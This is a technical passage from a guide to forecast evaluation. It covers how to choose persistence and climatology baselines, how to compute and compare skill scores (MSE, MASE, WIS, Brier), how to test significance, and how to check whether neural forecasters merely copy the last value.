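A seasonal cycle distorts r. In a place with cold winters, temperatures twelve months apart are strongly correlated even if an unusually warm July does not make the next July more likely to be unusually warm. The forecaster should therefore calculate r from departures from the seasonal normal and hold the departure constant rather than the raw value, as described earlier.

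Some series have no usual level. In a random walk, each value is the previous one plus an independent shock. Persistence then has an MSE of h times the variance of the shocks, and no forecast made from past values can do better. There is no crossover, and damping makes the forecast worse because it pulls it towards an average that the series does not tend to return to.

Many prices behave roughly like this, but published figures are often averages, which complicates the no-change forecast. *The New Benchmark for Forecasts of the Real Price of Crude Oil* (2020) points out that if daily prices are unpredictable, the best forecast of next month's average is the last daily price rather than last month's average. The monthly average is out of date by the end of the month because it weights prices from the first week as heavily as those from the last. For averaged economic series, using the last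 daily value can in theory improve accuracy by as much as 45 per cent. A model can therefore beat the conventional no-change forecast just by using more recent prices.

Changes in variance move the crossover. Suppose departures have a standard deviation of s₁ at the origin and s₂ at the target. The MSE is then s₂² for climatology and s₁² + s₂² − 2rs₁s₂ for persistence, so persistence beats climatology only if r exceeds s₁/(2s₂). If the standard deviation doubles between origin and target, an autocorrelation above 0.25 is enough. If it halves, persistence cannot beat climatology, because r would have to exceed 1. This matters for diseases such as influenza, whose case numbers vary far more in winter than in summer.

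Real errors also tend to be larger than the formulas suggest. Voyant and colleagues proved in their 2022 benchmark paper that the best weight is the autocorrelation, but they warned that forecasts don't achieve the theoretical error in practice. The formulas assume that the series is red noise, which may be wrong, and measurement error adds to the total error. The forecaster must also estimate r and the usual value from a limited record.

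### Sunlight: the error measure changes the ranking

Alonso-Suárez, Aicardi and Marchesoni-Acland (2022), in *Analysis of persistence-based solar irradiance forecasting benchmarks*, compared the three baselines at four sites in the Pampa Húmeda, the humid plains of south-eastern South America. They also tested averaged persistence, which uses the mean of the last n values, and a regression on the last five values. All the methods forecast the ratio of measured sunlight to the sunlight expected under a cloudless sky. They scored the methods on hourly and ten-minute data from 2020.

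On hourly data, the blend had by far the lowest RMSE of the simple baselines at every horizon, and it nearly matched the regression. Averaged persistence was no better than the latest value at short horizons and no better than climatology at long ones. On ten-minute data, the blend was still best, but averaged persistence came close to it for about the first hour. The results shown use 2020 data for both fitting and scoring, though fitting on other data made only a slight difference.

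Using mean absolute error (MAE) instead of RMSE changed the ranking. Plain persistence was competitive up to about three hours ahead, and climatology did much worse than it had on RMSE. On ten-minute data, averaged persistence with the best n for each horizon had the lowest MAE.

Normally distributed errors would not produce this change, because their MAE is always about 0.8 times their RMSE. But the sky often switches between clear and cloudy. Suppose the ratio is 1 in a clear hour and 0.5 in a cloudy one, both are equally common, and each hour has an 80 per cent chance of being the same as the last. The autocorrelation is then 0.6. After a clear hour, persistence predicts 1, damped persistence 0.9 and climatology 0.75.

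| Baseline | MAE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Damped persistence | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Climatology | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Persistence is exactly right four times out of five and misses by 0.5 otherwise, while damped persistence misses by 0.1 in the first case and 0.4 in the second. Damped persistence scores better on squared error, which gives large misses more weight, but plain persistence scores better on absolute error. This is probably at least part of the reason for the South American results. A model scored on absolute error can therefore beat damped persistence and still lose to plain persistence.

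Marchesoni-Acland and Alonso-Suárez saw little sense in using any form of smart persistence as a benchmark beyond the horizon at which the long-run mean (climatology) becomes more accurate than every short average, because climatology is then harder to beat.

### Rivers: weather or flow as the thing that persists

The European Flood Awareness System forecasts river flow across Europe on a grid of five-kilometre squares. It feeds weather forecasts into a hydrological model, which calculates how rain and melting snow reach the rivers. Pappenberger and colleagues tested 23 benchmarks for the system, using daily forecasts from 2009 to 2012 that looked one to ten days ahead. They used the continuous ranked probability score, which measures the distance between a forecast's probabilities and the outcome. For a single-value forecast, this equals the absolute error.

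Some benchmarks used only past flows, such as the latest flow or the long-run average. Others fed simple assumptions about the weather into the hydrological model. One of these repeated the latest rainfall and temperature on every day of the forecast, and another used the weather that followed the same calendar date in each of the past 20 years.

Among the benchmarks based on flow alone, persistence benchmarks did best and long-run averages did worst at every horizon. The published percentages imply that using the latest flow as the forecast gave about 29 per cent of the error of the long-run average over the first two days, and about 58 per cent from day three to day ten. River flow changes slowly enough that the long-run average did not overtake persistence within ten days.

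The weather-driven benchmarks were harder to beat. Repeating the latest weather was best for the first two days, and using the 20 years of past weather was best after that. The crossover from persistence to climatology came much sooner for weather than for flow because weather changes faster than rivers. The best benchmark also depended on how high the river was. For the highest fifth of flows, it was the latest weather at all horizons. For the lowest fifth, it was past temperatures with no rain, presumably because rivers are usually low in dry spells.

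The study calls skill "naïve" when it appears only because the benchmark is too easy. Over the first two days, a forecast no better than repeated weather would score 0.34 against the latest flow and 0.81 against the long-run average. For the lowest flows, the score against the long-run average would reach 0.99.

However, most of these results compare forecasts with simulated rather than measured flows. The simulated flows came from running the same hydrological model on observed weather, which gave a value for every square, including those without a gauge. This favours the weather-driven benchmarks, because any fault in the model affects both the benchmark and the flows used to judge it. At real gauges the ranking reversed. The average flow of the past 7 or 30 days had the lowest errors and the latest flow also did well, while the benchmark using 20 years of weather was among the worst at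 short horizons. The model had not been corrected to match the measured flow at the forecast origin, so its forecasts started from the wrong flow.

The weather-driven benchmarks already contain a model of how rivers respond to rain, so beating them shows only that the weather forecasts add skill. To show that the hydrological model adds skill too, the forecaster needs measured flows and a benchmark without the model.

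A long-run average is also too easy a baseline for seasonal rivers. Hydrologists commonly use a skill score called the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, whose baseline is the mean observed flow. *The impact of benchmark selection on spatial patterns of model evaluation metrics* (Coderre, Knoben and colleagues, 2026) replaces that baseline with each of 20 simple alternatives in 960 North American river basins. In several basins with strongly seasonal flow, the model scored above 0.5 against the mean but below zero against the hardest alternative. Much of its score against the mean apparently came from reproducing the seasons.

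### Ten baselines for COVID-19 and influenza

The most direct evidence of how much the choice of baseline matters comes from epidemic forecasting. *Mind the Baseline* (Stapper and Funk, 2025) sets out criteria for a suitable baseline and compares ten kinds on data from the COVID-19 and influenza forecast hubs. Within the same set of influenza models, the share that beat the baseline ranged from 10 to 93 per cent, depending on which baseline was used.

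The software package *R Interface to ForecastBaselines.jl* offers ten baseline models. They include the latest value, the mean of recent or all past values, the values on similar dates in the past, a fitted trend and exponential smoothing. Others are small statistical models with several parameters to estimate. Someone could defend any of these as a simple baseline for influenza, which has both strong week-to-week persistence and a winter season.

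The choice of baseline also changed the ranking of the models, in some cases substantially. This can happen if models forecast different weeks, or if someone calculates skill separately for each place and then averages it. In both cases, the errors are divided by different numbers, whereas dividing them all by the same number would leave the order unchanged. Suppose model A forecasts only a calm week, with an error of 4, and model B forecasts only a week in a surge, with an error of 30. If persistence has errors of 5 and 60 in those weeks, the skill scores are 0.2 for A and 0.5 for B. If a seasonal baseline has errors of 8 and 40, they are 0.5 for A and 0.25 for B.

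No baseline met all of Stapper and Funk's criteria. One conflict was that well-calibrated baselines did not necessarily forecast well. A baseline is well calibrated if, for example, its 90 per cent ranges contain the outcome 90 per cent of the time. A range that covers nearly every value from past winters can have the right coverage and still be too wide to be much use for forecasting next week. Choosing a baseline for its calibration may therefore mean using one that is easy to beat.

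### A strict baseline or a simple one

Murphy's principle favours the strictest baseline available. Pappenberger and colleagues agree, reserving the term "real skill" for a forecasting system that no benchmark requiring fewer resources can beat. *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research* goes further, recommending that, as far as possible, the comparison be a published model that has already improved significantly on simple ones, where such a model exists.

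A baseline can also contain a good deal of knowledge about the subject. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) tested forecasting models on simulated worlds, one of which contained an epidemic among 5,000 people. Nineteen models beat a baseline that predicted the usual change, but only seven beat a standard epidemic model, which divides people into susceptible, infected and recovered. The epidemic model used the contact rate and other parameters given in the description of the world. A forecasting model could therefore beat the usual-change baseline in that world without making good use of the information it had.

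A simple baseline is easy for everyone to reproduce and understand. Cramer and colleagues described the last-value baseline of the American COVID-19 hub as a "neutral model" that provides a simple reference point. It doesn't require estimating r or deciding which years are normal, and a new epidemic may have no past seasons from which to do either. A baseline that changes with the place and horizon also makes scores harder to compare, since a skill of 0.1 against damped persistence may be harder to achieve than 0.3 against climatology.

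Picking the hardest baseline separately for each place also has a statistical problem. If 20 baselines are equally good and their measured errors vary independently by chance, the best of them will look, on average, about 1.9 standard errors better than it is. Coderre and colleagues took the lowest of 20 scores in each basin, so chance may explain some of the cases where a model scored slightly worse than the baseline. Many of the baselines are probably similar to each other, which would make the effect smaller. Choosing the baseline on earlier data would remove the effect.

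A strict baseline can still allow comparison between studies. *Verification of deterministic solar forecasts* recommends the blend of persistence and climatology, together with the RMSE, as a single standard so that people can compare forecasts from different places and periods, with appropriate caveats. The blend is strict and has a fixed formula, although its weight depends on the data. Where the record is long enough to estimate that weight, the blend is the better main baseline for squared error. Plain persistence and climatology are so easy to compute that they are worth reporting too, which keeps the results comparable with older studies.

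### A rule of choice

The following procedure uses only data from before the test period:

1. **Check for a usual level.** If the series behaves like a random walk, use persistence, starting from the most recent value available and not from an average. If it has a clear trend, remove the trend before calculating departures, and add it back to the forecast.
2. **Take out the season.** Calculate the normal for each time of year or day, and work with departures from it. If the record is too short for this, say so and use persistence.
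3. **Estimate r at each horizon.** Above 0.5, persistence is the harder of the two simple baselines, and below 0.5 it is climatology. Add damped persistence, especially when r is between about 0.3 and 0.8, where it lowers the MSE by at least 9 per cent compared with either.
4. **Match the error measure.** For squared error, use means and a damping weight of r. For absolute error, use medians, choose the weight that gives the lowest absolute error on past data, and include undamped persistence.
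5. **Write the choice down.** Record the formula, the data for estimating it and the main baseline before seeing any model's score.

The last step matters because an evaluator has many reasonable options. Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, compared forecasting methods on 67 months of data from 1,887 customers of an online marketplace. With the same data, horizon and period, the company's own baseline came second of nineteen when they scored forecasts of the market total, but twenty-third of twenty-five when they scored each customer separately. An evaluator who had seen both results could have chosen the one that suited their argument.

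Researchers who fix the main baseline in advance can still add others later, provided they disclose the additions. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* specified only a last-value baseline in advance. The researchers later added exponential smoothing and an extrapolation of the last two observations because they wanted comparisons that were simple but not completely naive. They stated which baseline they had specified first, so readers can give the later comparisons less weight.

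## Calculating skill and checking that it is not chance

A skill score is easy to calculate, but the choice of cases and the method of averaging can change its size and even its sign. A fair comparison has six steps:

1. Choose the forecast origins, horizons, baseline and error measure before seeing any scores.
2. At the first origin, make the model's forecast and the baseline forecast from the data available by then.
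3. Move the origin forward and repeat until the end of the test period.
4. Score the model and the baseline on the same cases, where a case is one origin and one horizon at one place.
5. Calculate skill separately for each horizon.
6. Estimate how much the skill could vary by chance.

Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, warn that moving the forecast origin forward makes leakage easy, because each test value later becomes training data. For example, if a forecaster first rescales the series by its overall mean, even the earliest forecast contains information from the end of the record.

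A model will also look too good if its team skips the days on which it tends to fail, even if the baseline skips them too. In *EnergyBench*, Genov, Martinez Alonso and Bergmeir (2026) describe a daily test of forecasts for European electricity markets that leaves out failed runs. They consider this defensible only because they run every model themselves, so nobody can choose which days to miss. *fev-bench* (2025), a collection of forecasting tasks, instead gives a failed model the baseline's error, so its skill on that task is zero.

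Skill often varies greatly with the forecast horizon. Coroneo and Iacone (2024), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, forecast euro-area inflation for the 44 quarters from 2010 to 2020 using a first-order autoregression, which is damped persistence with a fitted weight. One of their baselines was the average of the previous ten years. The skill scores in the last column follow from the two MSEs.

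| Horizon in quarters | MSE of damped persistence | MSE of ten-year average | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.135 | 0.970 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.350 | 1.017 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.710 | 1.094 | 0.35 |
| 6 | 1.045 | 1.150 | 0.09 |
| 8 | 1.312 | 1.191 | −0.10 |

Averaging the errors over all eight horizons gives a skill of 0.30, which hides the large advantage at one quarter and the small loss at eight quarters.

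### Converting between relative measures

People in different fields use different measures to report the same comparison. The table shows four common measures for the guide's temperature forecasts from the first section, which had an MSE of 7.5, compared with 21 for persistence.

| Measure | Definition | Guide's forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Squared-error skill score | 1 − MSE / persistence MSE | 0.64 |
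| Theil's U2 | √(MSE / persistence MSE) | 0.60 |
| Mean absolute scaled error (MASE) | MAE / average one-step change in the fitting data | 0.50, if that average is 5 degrees |
| Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency | 1 − MSE / variance of the observed values | 0.67 |

The squared-error skill score equals 1 − U2², and the skill score based on the RMSE equals 1 − U2. A U2 of 1 therefore means a tie with persistence, and lower is better. Some papers leave out the square root. *Forecast Evaluation and Combination* (Diebold and Lopez, 1995), for example, defines U as the ratio of the two MSEs, which is 0.36 here. A reader who mistook this figure for U2 would calculate a squared-error skill of 0.87 instead of 0.64.

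Theil also proposed a measure called U1, which runs from 0 to 1 and involves no baseline. The Economics Network's *Forecast Evaluation using Theil's Inequality Coefficients* gives an example in which U1 favours the worse of two forecasts. The series alternates between −1 and 1. One forecast stays at zero in all but the last period and has an MSE of 0.98, while the other swings three times as far as the series and has an MSE of 4. U1 is 0.96 for the first forecast and 0.50 for the second. U2 ranks them correctly, at 0.50 and 1.00.

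The MASE divides a forecast's errors by the average absolute error of one-step persistence forecasts in the data used to fit the model. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, which proposed the measure, points out that dividing by the baseline's test errors instead requires several forecasts of the same series. A test with a single origin has only one error at each horizon, and that error may be zero. The fitting data usually contain many one-step changes, and their average size is zero only if the series never changed.

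With this denominator, a MASE of 1 does not mean that a model ties with persistence over the test period. In a random walk with normally distributed shocks, the average persistence error grows with the square root of the horizon, so persistence has a MASE of about 2 at four steps. A model with a MASE of 1.6 at that horizon would have a skill of 1 − 1.6/2 = 0.2. Dividing the model's MASE by the baseline's on the same test cases cancels the denominator. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) does this with a seasonal naive baseline.

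A model can have a high Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency and still be less accurate than persistence, because the efficiency uses the mean observed value as its baseline. If daily river flow has an autocorrelation of 0.95, persistence has an MSE of 2 × (1 − 0.95) = 0.1 times the variance, and so an efficiency of 0.9. A model with an efficiency of 0.85 has an MSE of 0.15 times the variance, so its skill against persistence is 1 − 0.15/0.10 = −0.5.

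### Scoring probabilities and ranges

The Brier score for a set of probability forecasts is the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability of an event and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. The Brier skill score is one minus the ratio of the forecasts' Brier score to the baseline's.

Suppose a forecaster gives rain probabilities of 0.8, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 for four days, and it rains on the first and last. The squared errors are 0.04, 0.09, 0.01 and 0.36, so the Brier score is 0.125. If it usually rains on 30 per cent of days, climatology gives 0.3 each time and scores 0.29. The Brier skill score is 1 − 0.125/0.29, or 0.57.

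A low Brier score may only mean that the event is rare. If an event happens on one day in a hundred, a forecaster who always gives a probability of zero scores 0.01, though climatology scores slightly better at 0.0099. *Forecast verification* warns that the rarer the event, the more cases a stable Brier skill score needs.

For forecasts given as ranges, epidemic forecasters mostly use the weighted interval score (WIS), which Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain in detail. Let m be the median forecast and y the outcome. For each of K ranges, let α be the probability the forecaster puts outside the range, for example 0.1 for a 90 per cent range. With the standard weights, the score is

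WIS = [½ × |y − m| + sum over ranges of (α/2 × width + distance of y outside the range)] / (K + ½)

The score increases when a range is wider or misses the outcome. Suppose a model and a persistence baseline both forecast weekly hospital admissions, and the actual number is 120.

| | Model | Persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 100 | 90 |
| 50% range | 90 to 115 | 80 to 100 |
| 90% range | 70 to 140 | 50 to 130 |
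| Median term | ½ × 20 = 10 | ½ × 30 = 15 |
| 50% range term | 0.25 × 25 + 5 = 11.25 | 0.25 × 20 + 20 = 25 |
| 90% range term | 0.05 × 70 = 3.5 | 0.05 × 80 = 4 |
| WIS (sum / 2.5) | 9.9 | 17.6 |

The model's relative WIS is 9.9/17.6 = 0.56, so its skill is 1 − 0.56 = 0.44. The persistence forecast would be much easier to beat without ranges. The WIS of a single-value forecast equals its absolute error, so a forecast of 90 alone would score 30, and the model's skill would rise to 0.67 with no change in its forecasts.

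A forecast that misses the outcome still gets a better WIS for being close. Bracher and colleagues compared two forecasts of a count that turned out to be 190, one with a mean of 60 and a narrower one with a mean of 80. The forecast with a mean of 80 had the better (lower) WIS, at 87.8 against 103.9. The forecast with a mean of 60 had the better logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability given to the exact outcome, because its wider spread made 190 slightly less improbable.

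"Relative WIS" can also mean an average over many pairs of models. In *EpiFlow* (2026), a study of disease forecasts from wastewater, a model's relative skill is the geometric mean of its score ratios with all the models. This helps when teams forecast different weeks, provided each ratio uses only the weeks that both teams forecast. The baseline in *EpiFlow* was ARIMA, a fitted statistical model, so the results do not show whether a model beat persistence.

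### Averaging errors or averaging ratios

Suppose the baseline has errors of 1 and 10 on two days, and the model has errors of 3 and 6. The model's average error is 4.5 and the baseline's is 5.5, so the skill, which is one minus the ratio of model error to baseline error, is 0.18. But the ratios for the two days are 3 and 0.6, which average 1.8 and give a skill of −0.8. The same forecasts therefore look better than the baseline if the errors are averaged before dividing, and worse if the ratios are averaged afterward.

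The average of ratios depends heavily on days when the baseline is nearly right. If the baseline's error on the first day had been 0.01 instead of 1, the ratio for that day would have been 300. If the value had not changed at all, as often happens with small counts, persistence would have had no error and the ratio would have been infinite. Genov and colleagues avoid the problem within each series by adding up the model's errors and the baseline's errors separately before dividing.

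Adding up errors across series gives the most weight to the series with the largest errors. In a test on weekly deaths by state, those would mostly be the most populous states. Genov and colleagues therefore calculate one ratio per series and take the geometric mean, so that each series has equal weight.

The geometric mean treats ratios symmetrically. If a model has half the baseline's error on one series and twice its error on another, the geometric mean of the ratios is 1, which indicates a tie. The ordinary mean is 1.25, so the model appears 25 per cent worse than the baseline. Dividing the baseline's error by the model's instead also gives an ordinary mean of 1.25, which makes the baseline appear 25 per cent worse.

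Changing the baseline multiplies every model's geometric mean by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same if all the models forecast the same cases. Scores can also be converted from one baseline to another by division. On electricity prices, Genov and colleagues found that Chronos-2, a pretrained network from Amazon, had 0.350 times the error of repeating the price from a week earlier. Repeating yesterday's price had 0.476 times that error. Dividing 0.350 by 0.476 gives 0.74, so the network's skill falls from 0.65 against last week's price to 0.26 against yesterday's.

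Near-zero errors can still distort a geometric mean. *fev-bench* limits each ratio to between 0.01 and 100, and *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) does the same with a last-value baseline. The limit reduces the effect but does not remove it. If a model has a ratio of 0.8 on nine series and 100 on a tenth that barely moved, the geometric mean is 1.30 and the skill is −0.30, even though the model beat the baseline on nine of the ten series.

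### False skill from pooling different climates

Suppose temperatures at two sites have means of 10 °C and 30 °C, both with a variance of 1, and each site supplies half the cases. A forecaster who knows nothing about the day's weather and always forecasts each site's mean has an MSE of 1.

If the evaluator uses the pooled mean of 20 °C as climatology, the MSE of climatology is 10² + 1 = 101. The forecaster's skill is then 1 − 1/101, or about 0.99. The skill is 0 when measured against each site's own mean. The score of 0.99 shows only that the forecaster knows which site is warmer.

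Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, showed this error in standard weather scores. They simulated two islands with completely unpredictable weather and drew each island's daily forecasts at random from its own climate. They scored the forecasts on whether the temperature would be above zero. As they moved the islands' average temperatures apart, one above zero and the other below, the skill scores pooled across both islands rose, even though the forecasts contained no information about the day's weather.

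If the islands' means are 1 and −1 and the standard deviation is 1, the event has a probability of 0.84 on the warm island and 0.16 on the cold one. Forecasts of those probabilities have a Brier score of 0.133. Forecasts of the pooled frequency, 0.5, have a score of 0.25, so using them as the baseline gives the first set a false skill of 0.47.

Hamill and Juras found a similar problem in rain forecasts for the United States over 25 winters. They used the equitable threat score, which counts correct forecasts of an event after subtracting those expected by chance. For more than 5 millimetres of rain in a day, the score was about 0.415 when they pooled the whole country. It fell to about 0.28 when they grouped places with similar rain frequencies, scored each group and averaged the results. The difference arose partly because pooling gave more weight to wet regions, where the forecasts scored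 better.

Pooling across seasons or times of day can cause the same error. The simplest remedy is to calculate skill against the local, seasonal climatology and average the results. Another is to redefine the event so that it is equally common everywhere, such as a temperature above the local median. Small groups give noisy scores, however, so an evaluator with little data may have to pool some groups. Hamill and Juras also recommend scoring a climatology forecast as if it were the model and checking that its skill is zero.

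Persistence is less vulnerable because the last value already reflects the local climate. If successive days at the two sites are independent, persistence has an MSE of 2, and a forecast of the site mean has a skill of 0.5 against it. That advantage is real, but it comes entirely from knowing the climatology.

### Testing whether the advantage is real

Even in a random walk, where persistence is the best possible forecast, some methods will beat it by chance, as Hewamalage and colleagues note. The usual check is the Diebold–Mariano test. For each case, subtract the model's score from the baseline's to get a difference d. With n cases at horizon h, the test statistic is

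DM = mean of d / √(V/n), where V = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + … + γₕ₋₁)

Here γ₀ is the variance of the differences and γₖ is the covariance between differences k steps apart. In a large sample, a statistic beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5 per cent level. Pairing the scores removes much of the variation that affects both forecasts, such as that caused by an unusually difficult day. The test also works with scores for probability forecasts, as *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) describes. *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error* (Franses, 2016) found that the MASE fits the test but various other criteria do not.

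For the eight temperature forecasts, the differences in absolute error are 1, −1, 1, 5, 5, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean is 1.5 and their variance is 4.5, so the statistic is 1.5/√(4.5/8) = 2.0, just significant by the large-sample rule. But eight cases are not a large sample. *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026) uses a standard correction that multiplies the statistic by

√[(n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n) / n]

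and compares it with a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The statistic falls to 1.87 and the threshold rises to 2.36, so the guide's forecasts are not significantly better than persistence despite a skill of 0.38 on absolute error.

The covariances in V matter because multi-step forecasts overlap. If a forecaster predicts seven days ahead every day, Monday's and Tuesday's forecasts have six days in common. A storm on Friday can spoil both, so their errors are not independent. Diebold and Lopez explain that the errors of even the best possible h-step forecasts are correlated up to h − 1 steps apart. One solution is to split the seven-day forecasts into seven series, each containing every seventh forecast, and test each series at a stricter level of 5/7 per cent.

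Naive baselines often create correlation beyond h − 1 steps. A climatology forecast, for instance, is too low day after day during a long warm spell. Coroneo and Iacone simulated this with a baseline that ignored a slowly changing predictor. In samples of 50 forecasts with equal true accuracy, the test should have found a difference 5 per cent of the time. When the predictor's autocorrelation was 0.9, it did so 11 to 35 per cent of the time, depending on how they estimated V. The test also detected real differences less often, in at most 21 per cent of samples when the autocorrelation was 0.8, compared with up to 89 per cent without autocorrelation.

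A long record can contain little independent evidence. If the score differences behave like red noise with autocorrelation a from one step to the next, n of them are equivalent to about n(1 − a)/(1 + a) independent cases. For a year of daily forecasts with a = 0.95, this gives 365 × 0.05/1.95, or about nine. An evaluator who treated all 365 days as independent would underestimate the standard error by a factor of about six.

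In Coroneo and Iacone's inflation example, the one-quarter differences had an autocorrelation of 0.85, so by this formula the 44 quarters were equivalent to only three or four independent cases. The model's MSE was 86 per cent lower than that of the ten-year average, but the difference was significant at the 5 per cent level only with some methods of estimating V.

Block resampling instead gives a confidence interval for the skill score itself. The evaluator divides the test period into blocks of consecutive days, draws blocks at random with replacement until the sample is as long as the original, and recalculates the score. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of the scores form the interval. The blocks must be long enough that each has little correlation with the next. Resampling adds no new data, so the interval is unreliable if the record contains only a few such blocks.

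Forecasts for different places on the same day are not independent either. Genov and colleagues had up to 532 combinations of day and series, but from only 32 days. They estimated the uncertainty of their model ratings by resampling whole days, because one day's weather affects all the series. Resampling single days still ignores the correlation between consecutive days, so their intervals may be too narrow. *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (2026) similarly resamples 55 groups of related cases from a benchmark of 97 test cases.

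Bracher and colleagues point out that the Diebold–Mariano test has no widely accepted extension to multiple places or horizons. A practical compromise is to average the score differences over all places for each date, then test the resulting series separately for each horizon.

Comparing many models with one baseline also makes some look better by chance. If 20 models are exactly as accurate as the baseline, on average one of them will differ significantly from it at the 5 per cent level. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting research, describes tests by White and Hansen that correct for searching through many models.

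## Testing whether a learned forecaster does more than repeat the last value

When a series changes slowly, a learned forecaster can score very well by copying its latest input. If successive values have an autocorrelation of 0.99, persistence explains 98 per cent of the variance by the formula given earlier. A model that explains 98.1 per cent therefore removes only a twentieth of the error that persistence leaves, despite its high score.

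### How a model learns to copy

Training gradually adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its error on past data, usually the squared error. In this example, the simple rule of copying the latest input removes 98 per cent of that error. Anything else the model could learn, such as how a rise turns into a fall, can only reduce the remaining 2 per cent, much of which may be noise.

Copying can also be the right answer. Andreoletti (2026), in *Forecast collapse of transformer-based models under squared loss in financial time series*, starts from a standard result: the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the possible futures, given the past. Write the next change in the series as g + e, where g is the part that the past predicts and e is an unpredictable shock with variance v. A model that forecasts a change of m has an expected squared error of

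v + average of (g − m)²

For an exchange rate, g is close to zero, so the best forecast is a flat line at the last value. A flexible model that has fitted the noise in its training data will still forecast changes, which add to its error. Andreoletti tested this on high-frequency euro–dollar rates with PatchTST, a Transformer (a neural network that learns how much weight to give each part of its input). PatchTST had larger errors than a simple linear model in a large majority of test windows.

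A persistence forecast is the observed series shifted right by the length of the horizon, so it looks excellent when the two are plotted over time. As Hewamalage and colleagues explain, viewers judge the small horizontal gap between the lines, but the error is the vertical gap. If a series rises by 20 units a day, a one-day-ahead persistence forecast is 20 units too low, even though the lines are only one day apart. A lag in the plot does not prove that the model is faulty, because even the best forecast of a random walk trails the series. Hewamalage and colleagues suggest plotting forecasts against outcomes, which removes the time axis. But with an autocorrelation of 0.99, persistence gives a tight diagonal in that plot too, so plotting predicted changes against actual changes is more revealing.

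### Skill against persistence at each horizon

The evaluator should first calculate skill against persistence separately for each horizon. Positive skill shows that the model does more than copy the last value, but the model may have learned only the average daily or seasonal cycle. For example, a temperature model that always predicts warmer afternoons than mornings will beat persistence in a forecast made at 6 a.m. for 3 p.m., even if it uses no information about that day's weather.

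A model can also have positive skill and still miss the events that matter most. Laperre, Amaya and Lapenta (2020), in *Dynamic Time Warping as a New Evaluation for Dst Forecast*, trained a neural network to forecast Dst, an hourly index of the Earth's magnetic field that drops sharply in a magnetic storm. The network was an LSTM, which keeps a running memory as it reads a series, and its inputs were the last six hours of the index and of solar wind measurements. One hour ahead, its RMSE was 3.7 nanotesla, compared with 4.7 for persistence. Six hours ahead, it was 9.6, compared with 11.9. The skill score was therefore about 0.2 at both horizons. But in the three storms that Laperre and colleagues plotted, the network forecast the main drop late by about the length of the horizon, so the five-hour forecasts showed a sudden storm five hours after it began.

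The skill at one hour is probably too high as well. The published persistence forecasts were 2.2 nanotesla too high on average, which is hardly possible over a long record, because the errors of successive persistence forecasts almost cancel out. A second experiment in the same paper implies that the index typically changed by about 4.1 nanotesla from one hour to the next, and the RMSE of persistence should equal that change. The network's skill at one hour would then be only about 0.1.

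### Predicted and actual changes

One test is the correlation between the predicted change (the forecast minus the latest value) and the actual change (the outcome minus the latest value). It shows whether the model departs from the latest value at the right times and in the right direction. The economist Victor Zarnowitz used such correlations to judge business forecasts. A model that only repeats the latest value always predicts zero change, so its correlation is undefined.

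A positive correlation between predicted and actual changes may only reflect a return to the mean. If the variance is constant and the autocorrelation at the forecast horizon is r, a forecast that moves any fixed fraction of the way from the latest value to the mean has a correlation of √((1 − r)/2) with the actual changes. This is 0.07 when r is 0.99, 0.22 when r is 0.9 and 0.5 when r is 0.5. Climatology and damped persistence have the same correlation because it does not depend on the scale of the predicted changes. A model's correlation must be higher than this to suggest that it predicts more than a return to the mean.

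In their second experiment, Laperre and colleagues trained the network to forecast hour-to-hour changes in the index. The correlation with the actual changes was 0.63 for the first hour, well above the 0.11 expected from a return to the mean, but it fell to 0.39 for the second hour and 0.17 for the sixth. The original network looked far more skilful because its six-hour forecasts of the index itself had a correlation of 0.86 with the outcomes. Training on changes also improved the one-hour forecast. Adding the predicted change to the latest value gave an RMSE of 3.2 nanotesla, compared with 3.7 for the original network.

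### Distance from the latest value

A more direct check for copying is whether the forecasts are closer to the latest value than to the outcome. Kosma, Nikolentzos and colleagues call this "mimicking" in *Time Series Forecasting Models Copy the Past* (2022). They trained three kinds of neural network to forecast one step ahead, and the forecasts from every network mimicked on all five real-world datasets. The table shows the results for the LSTM. Its first three columns of figures are mean squared distances, in thousandths, and the skill scores and correlations are derived from them.

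| Series | LSTM to outcome | Last value to outcome | LSTM to last value | Skill against persistence | Correlation of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunspots | 5.74 | 6.83 | 3.57 | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| Electricity use | 3.59 | 5.06 | 1.49 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| Beijing air pollution | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| Solar power | 1.36 | 1.80 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Exchange rate | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.24 | −0.56 | 0.20 |

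If M, P and D are the three distances in column order, the correlation is (P + D − M)/(2√(PD)), apart from a small correction for the average change.

The definition of mimicking is too broad. Even the best possible forecast meets it if that forecast explains less than half the variance of the changes, because its error is then larger than the change it predicts. On four of the five series, the LSTM had positive skill and its predicted changes were clearly related to the actual ones. On the fifth, the exchange rate, copying the last value would have been more accurate than using the LSTM, which predicted changes almost as large as the actual ones but barely related to them.

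Laperre and colleagues measured copying by matching each stretch of the forecast to the stretch of observations it most resembled. In the three-hour forecasts, 36 per cent of the matches were with observations three hours too early, the latest available when the network made the forecast. Only 7 per cent were with the correct hour. For a pure persistence forecast, 99 per cent of the matches were three hours too early.

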